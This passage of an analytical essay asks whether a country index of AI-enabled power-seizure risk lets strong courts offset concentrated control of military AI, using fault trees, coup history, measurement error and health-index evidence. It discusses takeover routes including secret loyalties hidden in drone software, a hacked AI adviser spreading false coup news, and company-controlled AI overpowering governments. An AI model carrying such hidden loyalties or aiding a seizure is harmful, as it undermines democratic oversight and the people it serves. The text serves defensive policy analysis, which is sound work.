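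The model covers only an attempt already under way, so it leaves out how institutions can influence who holds the powerful office and whether that person dares to try. It also assumes that the machines do as they are told, which sceptics of automated loyalty dispute. Within those limits, it makes the threshold view precise: with fewer than two independent people, better courts no longer reduce the chance that an attempt gets the force it needs.

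Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar rule for governments, though not as part of a country index: no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Keeping N at 2 would satisfy that rule. In the table, however, a plotter who needs one accomplice finds one in a tenth of cases even with strong institutions, which suggests that 2 is a low bar. Torges describes a risk that rises as the number of controlling nodes falls, but gives no level at which it suddenly becomes serious. An index could reasonably set its threshold at two people or at three, depending on how much risk its designers are willing to accept.

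### Small forces that seized a state

N also depends on how much force is decisive. Davidson and colleagues argue that a small force can be, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. They cite examples from *How to Prevent Coups d'État* by the political scientist Erica De Bruin: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana.

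The Gabon coup took place in February 1964 and lasted about two days, although the report dates it to 1963 and calls it successful. During the night of 17 February, some 150 soldiers, gendarmes and police officers led by lieutenants seized the presidential palace and pulled President Léon M'ba from his bed at gunpoint. No one fired a shot, and the senior officers stayed at home. French paratroopers then overthrew the new government and returned M'ba to office by the night of 19 February. The plotters had enough force to overcome Gabon's army of 600, which mostly stood aside, but not enough to resist France.

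In Dahomey, an officer named Maurice Kouandété overthrew President Christophe Soglo with 60 soldiers on 17 December 1967. France refused to recognise Kouandété or provide aid, and he was unpopular at home. Two days after the coup, he gave the presidency to a better-liked officer, Alphonse Alley, and became prime minister. Although Kouandété still had great influence and forced Alley out the following year, his soldiers could not make people accept him as president.

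Ghana fits the argument best. Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer who had led a coup in 1979, took power on 31 December 1981 and stayed in office until 2001. Even here, the figure of ten counts the soldiers who carried out the coup but leaves out everyone who could have stopped them and chose not to.

A list of successful coups also can't show how often small forces win, because it leaves out the attempts that other soldiers stopped. In June 1966, paratroopers in the Republic of the Congo seized part of the capital and cut its telecommunications, but more than 200 Cuban soldiers stationed there protected the government and its radio station, and the coup failed. In Mauritania in March 1981, loyal troops defeated a coup attempt after heavy fighting.

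De Bruin's broader findings support the idea that dispersal matters. According to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*, coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep presidential guards, militarised police or other armed bodies outside military command. However, The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports that such counterweights raise the risk that a coup will escalate. An index should also record whom a counterweight answers to, because a presidential guard helps against rebellious generals but strengthens a president who is seizing power.

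### If only part of the force is automated

Davidson and colleagues argue that a coup doesn't need the whole army, so control of automated force could decide the outcome even though no country is close to replacing all its soldiers with robots. In the invented army of ten units, for example, N fell to 1 when one officer controlled three automated units.

That result assumed that the other seven units would do nothing. Suppose instead that four of them would fight for the constitution and that the faction must outnumber them, so it needs five units. The officer has three and must recruit two human units, so N is 1 + 2 × 201, or 403. Automation has still helped the faction, which would need 1,005 people in an army of ordinary soldiers. But N is 1 rather than 403 only if the human soldiers stand aside.

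Davidson and colleagues list several reasons why soldiers might not resist a coup, including fear of bloodshed, intimidation, inertia, confusion about what is happening and a belief that the coup is popular. Their report says these reasons should carry less weight in an established democracy, because soldiers there expect one another to stay loyal. The argument that partial automation is enough for a coup is weakest here, since the loyalty that has kept coups rare would also give the soldiers in a half-automated army a reason to resist.

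The report does suggest ways around it. In one scenario, which involves no robot soldiers, officers with access to advanced hacking tools break into the AI adviser that most military personnel consult. They have it tell everyone that the coup has wide support and is already complete, and the rest of the army lets it happen. A head of state might also be able to stop automated units from intervening, even if they couldn't command them. If the four loyal units in the example depended on a network that the officer could switch off, N would return to 1.

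A partly automated force is also limited by whether its automated units can reach the capital and whether they need people to arm, launch and repair them. Anyone who could ground the drones by refusing to load them should be counted until a machine does that job too.

Keeping power may also take more than seizing it, as Kouandété found. Davidson and colleagues say that a ruler could defeat strikes and civil disobedience by replacing people with AI workers. This requires automating much of the economy, a far larger task than automating three units. Until then, a usurper with loyal drones still needs people to run the power stations and collect taxes, and a free press and strong unions can help those people refuse together. So although N measures who can take the state, a country's civic resilience still affects how long they can hold it.

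### Three claims that people run together

People who reject offsetting may be making any of three claims. The first is the weakest-link rule, under which the lowest component sets the score, whichever component it is. The second is a threshold rule, under which the other components stop mattering once a particular component passes some level of danger. The third and strongest is that dispersal of control always dominates, so the index should rank countries by it and use the other components only to break ties.

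All three put Country A last or joint last, so they are easy to confuse. An invented Country D shows how they differ. It has strong courts and widely dispersed force, but its government controls almost all of the press. The threshold rule here uses the arithmetic mean but caps the total at 20 when dispersal is below 20. On the earlier scale, one controlling body scores 0 and two score 20, so the cap applies to any country with fewer than two fully independent bodies. A's score of 10 could describe a country where a second official must approve but seldom has time to refuse.

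| Country | Institutions, civic resilience, dispersal | Weakest-link score | Threshold score | Dispersal-first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95, 90, 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 65, 65, 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 30, 35, 85 | 30 | 50 | 85 |
| D | 90, 10, 90 | 10 | 63.3 | 90 |

The argument about automated force doesn't support D's weakest-link score of 10. It explains why a person who needs no accomplices can defy the courts, but it doesn't show that a captured press would have the same effect in a country where many separate bodies control the weapons. A separate argument for that effect would have to rest on propaganda or elections.

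The argument also doesn't justify ranking C above B. In the table of probabilities, institutions make a large difference once many people must agree, and C's institutions are weak. Davidson and colleagues themselves describe an executive coup that needs no military AI. In it, a head of state gains sole use of a powerful AI workforce, wins elections through finely targeted messages, prosecutes opponents selectively and stages a cyberattack to justify emergency powers. Against such a coup, institutions still deserve the credit that defenders of offsetting give them, however few people control the drones.

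The argument does support a threshold on dispersal for routes that rely on automated force. The threshold applies when one person, or a group that acts as one, controls enough force to defeat whoever would resist, and the machines will obey. In a country that meets those conditions, the courts can do little to stop a seizure by this route once it has begun. Closing the other routes doesn't close this one, so a cap on the total makes sense even for a country as well governed as A. How low the cap should be depends partly on how likely anyone is to take this route, which N cannot show.

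## The case that institutions and AI control act on each other

A cap on the total applies no matter how unlikely anyone is to use the drones. An arithmetic mean credits a country for good courts even on a route where the plotters never face a judge. People who hold the third view think both rules go wrong because they combine features of a country, whereas a seizure of power happens by a particular route that needs several conditions at once. To take power with drones, someone must control enough of them, and the courts, legislature and officers must fail to stop the order. Removing either condition closes that route, though the same person may have another.

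### Routes as fault trees

Engineers analyse accidents with a diagram called a fault tree. They start with the failure they want to avoid, called the top event, and work back through everything that could cause it. The diagram has two main symbols. An AND gate means that every condition below it must hold, as when a car fails to stop because its foot brake and handbrake have both failed. An OR gate means that any one condition is enough, as when a car fails to start because the battery is flat or the tank is empty.

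NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) treats each accident sequence as an AND, meaning that every event in it must happen. For example, a fire breaks out and the systems that should have contained it also fail. In a large analysis, engineers join the sequences under a single OR gate, so any one of them is enough. The Space Shuttle analysis can include tens of thousands of sequences, but a much smaller analysis may still be useful. Three trees were enough for a complete overview of the Minuteman missile. A tree for power seizures would have the same shape, with AND inside each route and OR across the routes.

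The handbook also shows how much an analyst can overestimate risk by assuming that every fault is fatal. Its example has two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Nine failures in ten are harmless because the other amplifier keeps working. Counting every failure gives a 2 in 1,000 chance of losing the system, while counting only those that would bring it down by themselves gives 2 in 10,000. A weakest-link index can overstate risk in the same way. If courts and dispersed command back each other up on a route, a low score on one doesn't leave that route open.

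Economists have a similar distinction. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, points out that the amount of a public good can depend on the sum of what people contribute, on the smallest contribution, or on the largest. The smallest sets the total when each person looks after one link of a chain, and the largest does when one success is enough for everybody. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates these last two cases with a city's defences. A wall of uneven height protects the city only as well as its lowest point, but if the city has several walls, only the highest matters. Varian adds that many systems are a mixture.

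A country facing a would-be usurper is one of these mixtures. The usurper can try several routes to power, each with several obstacles. Any one obstacle that holds is enough to block its route, but the usurper needs only one open route to succeed. Non-compensation therefore has two opposite forms. One open route can let a usurper take over a country that scores well on everything else, and blocking one condition the usurper needs can protect a country on a route where everything else favors the usurper. The weakest-link rule captures only the first form.

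If a power grab has to get past both the courts and the drone command, Country A (95 on institutions, 10 on dispersal) can still rely on its strong institutions when its concentrated drone command offers little resistance. If the power grab avoids the courts, Country A has only that weak protection. Country C (30 and 85) has the reverse problem. A faction that wants to take its capital with drones has to win over many separate commands, but an elected leader who packs the courts doesn't need those commands and faces only weak judges and a frightened press.

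Having several guards on one route can also lead each to rely on the others. Hirshleifer found that when only the best effort counts, people underprovide a public good even more than usual. In Varian's version, one party does all the work and the rest free-ride. A legislature might likewise approve a single drone command because it expects the courts to supervise the command, while the courts defer to the legislature on defence. Both results come from simple models of how much effort people choose to make, so they don't prove that legislatures behave this way. But they are a reason to doubt an estimate that multiplies the guards' chances of failure together as if each guard tried as hard as it would alone.

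### A worked example

Suppose that someone is willing to seize a state with automated force. The example needs three chances, all invented:

- **c = 0.5** is the chance that command of a decisive share of automated force is concentrated in this person's hands.
- **f = 0.2** is the chance that institutions fail to stop an openly illegal order.
- **s = 0.1** is the chance that a route exists that bypasses the institutions, such as a secret loyalty in the drones' software that no auditor has found.

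The attempt succeeds if command is concentrated and at least one of the other two conditions holds. The chance that neither holds is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which leaves 0.28 for at least one. So

risk = c × (1 − (1 − f)(1 − s)) = 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14

If reforms cut f from 0.2 to 0.02, the risk falls to 0.059, and if they cut f to zero, it falls to 0.05. Cutting c to zero removes the risk.

Institutions can therefore offset much of the risk from centralization, but they cannot lower it below c × s, the risk from routes that bypass them. In the example, the first round of reforms lowers the risk by about eight percentage points, and perfecting the institutions after that would lower it by less than one more point. At that stage the country would do better to look for hidden loyalties, since halving s would bring the risk down from 5.9% to about 3.5%.

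Cutting f by 0.1 lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points when c is 0.5, but by only 0.9 points when c is 0.1, so no fixed weight could reproduce the effect. Good institutions therefore lower the risk most where command is already concentrated, provided that they can still stop an open order there. People who think control of automated force decides the outcome would deny that institutions can do this.

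The formula also helps show where the two earlier views disagree. The table holds c at 0.5 and varies the other two numbers.

| Chance of a route around institutions (s) | Risk if f = 0.2 | Risk if f = 0.02 | Risk if f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 5.9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Anyone who lets strong courts completely offset concentrated control is assuming something close to the top row. In the bottom row, there is always a way around the institutions, so their quality makes no difference. Much of the argument between the two camps is about the size of s, which neither usually estimates.

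Dispersing control of AI also cannot eliminate the risk, because setting c to zero closes only the routes that need automated force. Suppose an elected leader also has a 5% chance, independent of everything else, of dismantling the checks by packing courts and rigging elections. The total risk is then 1 − 0.86 × 0.95, or about 18%, and perfect dispersal would still leave 5%.

### When the conditions move together

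The calculation assumes that the three conditions are independent, but they probably aren't. As NASA explains, the probability of each event in a sequence has to be conditional on the events before it. The value of f should therefore be the chance that institutions fail in a country where command is already concentrated, which may differ from their chance of failing in general.

The relation between concentrated command and institutional failure can change the risk a lot. Suppose command is concentrated in half of cases and institutions fail in 20% of cases overall. If all the failures occur where command is concentrated, f is 0.4 in that half and the risk is 23%. If they all occur in the other half, the risk is 5%. An analyst who knew c, f and s perfectly, but not how c and f were related, could only place the risk between those two figures. The link between f and s matters less here, since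 the risk would be 10% if a bypass existed only where institutions fail and 15% if the two never coincided.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a plausible reason for the bad case. It argues that economies and states have served people fairly well because they needed people to take part. As AI replaces workers and officials, that need disappears, and voting and consumer choice lose force. Companies that grow rich from the replacement can use their money to push policy and public opinion towards more of it, and all of this can happen without anyone planning it.

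They mainly worry that humanity as a whole will lose influence, rather than that a small group will seize power. But the process they describe would raise c and f together, since replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI can concentrate command and also removes the people who make court rulings effective. The argument is theoretical and doesn't quantify how closely the two are linked, but it suggests that 14% is more likely to be too low than too high for the invented country.

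Routes can also share a condition. In the example, the open order has a 10% chance of working and the bypass a 5% chance. Both need the same concentrated command, so treating them as independent gives a total of 14.5% instead of the correct 14%. The error grows with the number of routes. With ten different bypasses, each with a 10% chance of existing, and institutions that always stop open orders, the true risk is about 33%, but treating the bypasses as independent gives 40%. Engineers avoid this error by extending the tree downwards until it shows the shared condition.

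### Getting past one's own government

The estimates by nonplus also go route by route, and the post describes how each route would work and its key obstacle. The two routes with the largest estimates are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader make up just about a third of the 23% total, because the company's own government is an obstacle.

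The head of government is best placed to stop the company, so that obstacle largely disappears when he or she joins the plot. The plotters still have to get past judges, legislators and officers. An index that gave points for firm executive control over AI companies would therefore reward a country for closing one route while perhaps making a larger one easier. A decisive obstacle to the autocracy route is how far ahead the democracies abroad are.

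nonplus gives wide ranges for these figures, and the simple model behind some of them can keep a set of guesses consistent with one another but can't make them accurate. The 23% is also conditional on superintelligence and on AI systems that obey their controllers. A reader who gives that combination a 50% chance should count it as 11.5 percentage points of overall risk. And it describes the fate of the world, so nobody can simply copy it into a score for Germany or Brazil.

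Cotra (2026) gives reasons in *Could a company overpower nations?* to think governments are a weaker obstacle than this. If AI research sped up enough to turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in capability, the police and armed forces might have to depend on a single company's AI. The company could then exploit the secret loyalties and exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues describe.

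Cotra puts no probability on this and says much depends on how quickly AI improves. One reader, Linch, replied that partial or full nationalization was much more likely, and that it would give the executive branch a great deal of control over what the models are trained to do. That would move the danger back towards the head of government, which fits nonplus's ranking.

The disagreement is about how likely institutions are to restrain an AI company once control of AI is concentrated. A government may be able to stop an AI company today, but not once it needs that company's AI to investigate the company. An estimate of the state's strength made before it becomes dependent could be badly wrong afterwards.

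Cotra proposes two remedies. One would require companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally. The other would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that make it hard for anyone to secretly train in a different loyalty. A third party would have to verify both. The two remedies depend on each other, because forcing a company to sell its best model widely would also spread any hidden loyalty the controls missed.

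### Why the danger point differs between regimes

In Jeba Sania's case studies, AI too modest to threaten a democracy was already dangerous under an authoritarian government. One explanation, based on a route model, is that AI faces fewer obstacles where institutions have stopped blocking it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that c rises as AI improves, and that an analyst raises the alarm when the risk reaches 10%. Both countries have an s of 0.1. The democracy's institutions fail to stop an open order 10% of the time, and the autocracy's 90% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives the value of c at which the alarm sounds:

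c at the alarm = 0.1 ÷ (1 − (1 − f)(1 − s))

This is 0.53 for the democracy and 0.11 for the autocracy. The same technology also raises risk by different amounts in the two countries, which a simple mean could not show. If c rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in both, the democracy's risk goes from 3.8% to 9.5% and the autocracy's from 18.2% to 45.5%.

However, the democracy's advantage may not last, because more capable AI could also make institutions easier to bypass, for instance by hiding loyalties better. If s rises to 0.8 in both countries, the alarm sounds at 0.12 in the democracy and 0.10 in the autocracy. A threshold based on cases with weaker AI could therefore lead democracies to underestimate the risk from stronger AI.

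The public summary of Sania's cases gives no numerical thresholds, so the pattern needs more study before it goes into a formula. In an autocracy, "seizure" could also mean either the ruler tightening existing control or a rival trying to take over. Weak courts help both, but the rival also has to get past the ruler's guards. An index that covers autocracies has to specify which kind of seizure it is scoring.

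### Probabilities that nobody has

An obvious objection is that the numbers are made up. Engineers can test valves and look up how often they fail, but no one has a comparable record of AI-enabled power seizures. The uncertainties also compound, so if the true values of c, f and s could each be anywhere from half to double those in the example, the risk could be anywhere from 3.6% to 52%. An index that printed "14%" would overstate how precisely anyone knows the risk.

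The objection is right about the output, but it also applies to the arithmetic mean. Equal weights imply that one more point of institutional constraint makes every country safer by the same amount, however concentrated control of its drones is. Nobody has measured whether that is true either. A route model makes its guesses explicit, so readers can test others.

Evidence could narrow some of the guesses. NASA notes that when engineers lack data on a system, they can use data from older or similar systems to estimate the range of its likely performance. For f, an analyst could look at how often governments have obeyed rulings against them, or how often officers have refused unlawful orders. Those records come from states that relied on human subordinates, so the more a country automates, the wider the estimated range for f would be. Hardly any comparable evidence exists for s.

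An analyst can draw some conclusions without probabilities by listing only the conditions the plotters need for each route. Engineers call such a list a minimal cut set. If a route's list doesn't include the failure of a court, a legislature or an officer, no improvement in those institutions will close that route. If the same condition is on several lists, preventing it closes all of those routes. In the worked example, concentrated command was on both lists, which is why cutting c to zero removed the risk whatever f and s were.

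A harder problem is that usurpers, unlike faulty valves in a spacecraft, can choose the route most likely to succeed. At the start of the example, a plotter who can try only one route would choose the open order, which has a 10% chance of working, over the bypass, which has a 5% chance. After reforms cut f to 0.02, the open order's chance falls to 1%, so the plotter switches to the bypass. The reforms have therefore halved the danger, from 10% to 5%, but anyone who looked only at the open order would think they had cut it by nine tenths.

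A tree also contains only the routes its builder thought of, and each missing route makes the total too low. The handbook similarly warns that methods in which analysts fill in tables of possible faults can end up "mistaking form for substance". A country index would be especially prone to this because it would use the same template for dozens of governments. Analysts would need to look for routes specific to each country, such as a presidential guard with its own drones or a foreign supplier that can update the army's software.

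Governments could learn something about s before anyone attempts a seizure. A defence ministry could have one team plant hidden loyalties in test copies of its drone software and count how many its auditors miss. If the auditors missed three out of ten, s could hardly be close to zero for a plotter who could tamper with the real software. Catching all ten would show only that the auditors can find the kinds of hidden loyalty the test team knew how to plant.

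## The case for separate scores instead of one total

Each formula so far needs a number that nobody has. Letting good courts offset concentrated control requires a guess about how much of the courts' strength would survive that control. A cap needs a level, and a fault tree needs a probability for every branch. People who hold the fourth view would avoid these guesses by leaving out the total and publishing Country A's scores side by side: 95 for institutional constraint, 90 for civic and media resilience, and 10 for dispersal of control.

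### A democracy index with no democracy score

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, already publishes separate scores instead of one total. Version 10 of its indices covers 174 countries from 1975 to 2025 (Skaaning and Hudson 2026, *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology*). It uses 155 indicators from 23 data sets, according to the technical guide, *The Global State of Democracy Indices* (Tufis and Hudson 2026). Each country gets separate scores for representation, rights, rule of law and participation, with 17 narrower scores beneath them. There is no overall score for democracy, and Skaaning and Hudson advise users not to create one.

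They argue that a profile tells readers more than what they call a "mash-up" index, because countries can organise a democracy in different ways and fulfil its principles to different degrees. They also argue that anyone who wants to merge the four scores first needs a careful theory of how the scores fit together.

IDEA uses formulas at every lower level, so it doesn't object to them as such. When indicators rise and fall together, it treats them as signs of one underlying thing. Infant mortality, life expectancy, calorie supply and schooling all reflect basic welfare, and dropping one would change the result little. IDEA multiplies two components when they are distinct but both necessary. Its representation score is the product of voting rights and electoral competition, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A country with highly competitive elections (0.9) but restricted voting rights (0.5) gets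 0.45, while an average would give it 0.7.

So the best-known democracy data without a total include a rule that restricts offsetting in one place, where democratic theory says both parts are necessary. Before choosing such a rule, Skaaning and Hudson ask whether the parts interact and whether a high score on one can compensate for a low score on another. The first three views of Country A differ on these questions. IDEA's example supports leaving out the total if nobody can answer them, but people who accept the argument about automated force think they can, at least for one route.

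The separate scores also involve judgement. Voter turnout fits poorly with the other two parts of IDEA's participation score. The combined scale has a reliability of 0.71, below the 0.8 that the project normally requires, but IDEA kept turnout because it is so central to democracy.

IDEA also labels scores above 0.7 as high, those below 0.4 as low, and those in between as mid-range. With the same cutoffs on a 100-point scale, Country A would be high, high and low, Country B (65 on everything) would be mid-range throughout, and Country C (30, 35 and 85) would be low, low and high. A reader can see within seconds where A is weak, which its average of 65 conceals. Skaaning and Hudson urge caution with the labels, since countries just above and just below a cutoff may be nearly identical.

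### Aggregators and non-aggregators

People who build indicators were arguing over whether to combine them into one total long before AI became a concern. Sharpe (2004), in *Literature Review of Frameworks for Macro-indicators*, divides these people into two camps. Aggregators think a single figure can capture something real and attract the attention of the media, and therefore of policymakers. Non-aggregators prefer to stop at a good set of indicators, mainly because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary.

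Supporters of a single total can cite the Human Development Index, the UN's combined measure of health, education and income. The economist Amartya Sen, who did much to develop the theory of how to add up the welfare of a society's members, at first opposed such a crude total. He changed his mind after seeing the attention it drew, and Sharpe lists him among the index's key developers.

Another objection to separate scores is that people may not be able to read a table of them. Mazziotta (2024), in slides for a statistics webinar, argues that the human eye can't see more than three dimensions, so we need either fewer indicators or a composite. An index with three components is just within that limit. The CORDA pilot's five drivers would exceed it, and its 117 indicators would far exceed it.

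The most awkward argument that supporters of a single total make against separate scores is that readers will combine them anyway. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) quotes commentators who find the temptation to reduce a complex process to one figure "irresistible". Even researchers who avoid totals give in to it. Sharpe notes that many studies that don't calculate a total still print a scorecard counting how many indicators are rising and how many are falling.

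A newspaper that counted highs by IDEA's labels would wrongly put A first, because A has two, C has one and B has none. One that averaged the three scores would have A and B tied. If an index's publisher doesn't choose a rule for combining the scores, many readers will probably use the simplest one they know, and the simplest rules let A's courts and press make up for its drones.

Supporters of separate scores can reply that if a newspaper adds up the scores, its total doesn't carry the publisher's authority, and anyone who dislikes the total can go back to the published components. That is true, but the components help only readers who look at them. Publishing separate scores avoids endorsing a particular trade-off between courts and drones, but it doesn't stop readers from applying one.

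### How errors affect a minimum and a cut-off

A stronger argument for separate scores comes from measurement error. Suppose that a country's true score is 60 on all three components, and that each measurement has a standard error of 10, meaning that about two thirds of measurements fall within 10 points of the truth. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average of the three measured scores is expected to be 60, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. The minimum is expected to be only about 51.5, because it always picks out whichever component the analysts happened to underestimate most. For three equal components,

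expected minimum = true score − 0.846 × standard error

The gap grows with the number of components, although the country is no more dangerous.

| Number of components, each truly 60 | Expected average | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 54.4 |
| 3 | 60 | 51.5 |
| 5 | 60 | 48.4 |
| 10 | 60 | 44.6 |

The downward bias in the minimum also grows as the data get worse. With three components, the expected minimum is 55.8 if the standard error is 5 and 43.1 if it is 20. Two equally safe countries could score almost 13 points apart because one has poorer statistics.

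This bias mainly affects balanced countries. B's expected minimum is 56.5 instead of 65, while A's stays at about 10 because its dispersal score is so far below its other scores that it would be the lowest in practically every measurement. The bias narrows the gap between the two countries but leaves A last, so it justifies correcting a weakest-link score but not ranking A above B. A's minimum is also less precise than an average, because it has the standard error of a single component, 10 points, while the average of three has a standard error of 5.8.

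When an index uses a threshold, small errors in a score can put a country in the wrong category. Suppose an index caps the total of any country that scores below 25 on dispersal, and the standard error of that score is 10 points. The index would wrongly flag a country whose true score is 30 about 31% of the time, and would fail to flag a country whose true score is 20 just as often. If analysts assessed the first country twice, independently, there would be a 43% chance that only one assessment flagged it, and its total would then jump between the two because of measurement error alone.

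When most countries are safe, false alarms can make up a large share of the index's warnings. If 10 of 100 countries were truly at 15 and the other 90 were truly at 40, the index would flag about eight of the 10 dangerous countries and six of the 90 safe ones, so roughly four in ten of its warnings would be mistaken.

Separate scores can show this uncertainty. For most of its scores, IDEA publishes an interval of one standard deviation on either side, and Skaaning and Hudson tell users not to treat two countries as different if their intervals overlap. Under that rule, scores of 30 and 45 with a standard error of 10 would count as indistinguishable. An index could also replace the flag with a probability, which would be more useful to a defence committee. If nothing else is known about a country that scores 30 with the same standard error, the chance that its true score is below 25 is also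 about 31%.

Publishing the component scores separately doesn't make them more accurate. A committee deciding whether to split up a drone command must still choose a cutoff for acting on them.

### Finding out who controls the machines

Measurement error probably differs between components. Researchers can read public court rulings and count closed newspapers and jailed reporters, but governments classify their command arrangements, and anyone who gives a military AI a secret loyalty will try to hide it.

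Asking experts, the usual solution in political science, may not work either. V-Dem, whose surveys supply many of IDEA's indicators, assumes at least five experts for each score and strongly advises against using estimates based on three or fewer (quoted in Skaaning and Hudson). For many countries, it would be hard to find five people who know how the drones are commanded and are free to say so.

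The errors are also likely to overstate dispersal, because a count of approvals taken from official documents is an upper limit on the real number. Suppose a country's true dispersal score is 20 and its documents overstate it by 15 points. With the same standard error of 10, an index that flags countries below 25 would flag this one only 16% of the time, compared with 69% if the documents were accurate.

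Restricting offsetting has a drawback, because the rules that guard best against concentrated command rely most on dispersal scores, which have the weakest data. Dispersal supplies a third of the total under an arithmetic mean, but under a weakest-link rule or a cap, country A's total depends on its dispersal score alone.

The index should include dispersal even though it is hard to measure, with a wide interval around the score based on what outsiders can see. The OECD handbook warns that an index can lead to bad policies if its builders ignore whatever is hard to measure, though it also warns that data with large errors can produce disputable conclusions however good the method. Not knowing whether one office controls a country's drones is also no reason to assume that the country is less vulnerable.

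| Evidence | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement records | How many armed drones and robots a state buys, from whom and for which force | Secret programmes, and who can activate the weapons |
| Weapons-authorization rules | How many people must approve an attack, and whether they answer to separate bodies | Classified exceptions, and approvers who never refuse |
| Number of suppliers | Whether one company's software runs most of the force | A single AI model beneath several companies' products |
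| Audit rights | Whether a legislature or outside body may inspect code, logs and updates | Whether the auditors could recognise a hidden loyalty |

Audit rights are probably the most useful item, because they bear on hidden control and an analyst can check whether the law lets the auditor demand the software without the ministry's consent, and whether the auditor has ever done so. But audit rights are also an institutional constraint. If half of A's dispersal score came from evidence that actually measures its excellent institutions, the score would rise from 10 to 52.5 (half of 95 plus half of 10). A would move from low to mid-range, no cap would apply, and its arithmetic mean would rise from 65 to 79.2. Measures of dispersal that are easier to obtain may therefore depend more on the institutions that the index is meant to score separately.

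An index might do better to print the observations. A reader learns more from "one supplier, no outside audit, authorization rules secret" than from a score of 10, which also suggests that someone measured the command to the nearest point.

### The Global Health Security Index

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to infectious disease, and ranked the United States first. Within months, the United States had reported more COVID-19 deaths than any other country.

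The overall score is a weighted average of six categories, so a country's good laboratories can offset its public's distrust of the government. Researchers still disagree about how badly the index failed, so the American ranking doesn't prove that such offsetting is a mistake.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the index with deaths per million up to July 2020 and found a weak positive correlation of 0.31, meaning that countries the index rated as better prepared tended to report more deaths. By 2022, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, the index had failed most of the published tests.

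Timing accounts for part of this. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between a country's score and its death rate was +0.52. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates, as the index's makers would have hoped.

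*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that better-prepared countries record infections and deaths more fully, which makes them look worse. An index of AI control could similarly give secretive countries better scores.

To get around under-reporting, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used excess deaths, the number above what a normal year would bring, in 183 countries. To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died there if every age group had died at American rates. The correlation with the index was +0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths for populations of their age.

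The result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues switched to excess-death estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, which they say rely more on reported deaths. According to the GHS Index's website, some of the researchers work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

However, the index doesn't always predict outcomes, even when researchers correct for under-reporting. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) also made that correction in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, using estimates from the same institute that supplied Ledesma's main data. They looked separately at infection rates and the share of infected people who died in 177 countries, adjusting for age, income and other conditions. Preparedness indices had no meaningful association with either outcome. Trust was a better predictor, and if the link is causal, raising trust between people to Denmark's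 level everywhere might have prevented about 40% of infections.

The main remaining dispute is whether income explains the link between scores and outcomes, because rich countries tend to score well and also have other advantages. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson summarise their 2025 study, which used pre-pandemic scores and controlled for income and corruption. Outside island states, a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. On islands the score made no difference, presumably because they could close their borders.

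Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, are more sceptical. Across 59 countries, those with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when they compared advanced economies only with each other and emerging economies only with each other. They conclude that the index may mostly reflect a country's broader capacity. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, so their result doesn't refute the larger study. On balance, the index probably had some predictive value outside islands, but nobody has established how much of that value reflected wealth.

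The results for the six categories are more direct evidence for separate scores, because the total obscured the most informative category. In the analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, risk environment, which covers factors such as government effectiveness and public confidence, had a correlation of −0.59 with mortality. It accounted for about 35% of the variation between countries, compared with 15% for the overall score. Boyd and colleagues also found it the strongest of the six, and it was one of only two that mattered in the study by Jang and colleagues.

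An index's designers would have needed hindsight to know which low score should cap a country's total. Ledesma and colleagues found no clear link between a country's score for access to healthcare and lower mortality (the correlation was +0.14), although access seems an obvious concern in a pandemic. Capping the total of every country with poor access would have restricted offsetting but still singled out the wrong countries.

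The American ranking does not show that averaging was the mistake. The index didn't score the advantage of being an island, and no aggregation rule can make up for a missing component. A government can also have laboratories and plans and use them badly, and *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* questions whether comparisons with mortality can prove a preparedness measure invalid at all. These studies tested the published average and its categories. To test offsetting, researchers would have to recalculate the index with a geometric mean or a minimum and see whether it predicted deaths any better. They could do this with pandemic outcomes from about 180 countries, but there are no outcomes from AI-enabled power seizures to use in a similar test.

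## Whether institutions can restrain force that needs no soldiers

Courts and legislatures restrain armed force through the people who carry the weapons. Whether strong institutions can offset concentrated AI control depends on how much of this restraint would survive if machines replaced those people.

### Coups as a guessing game

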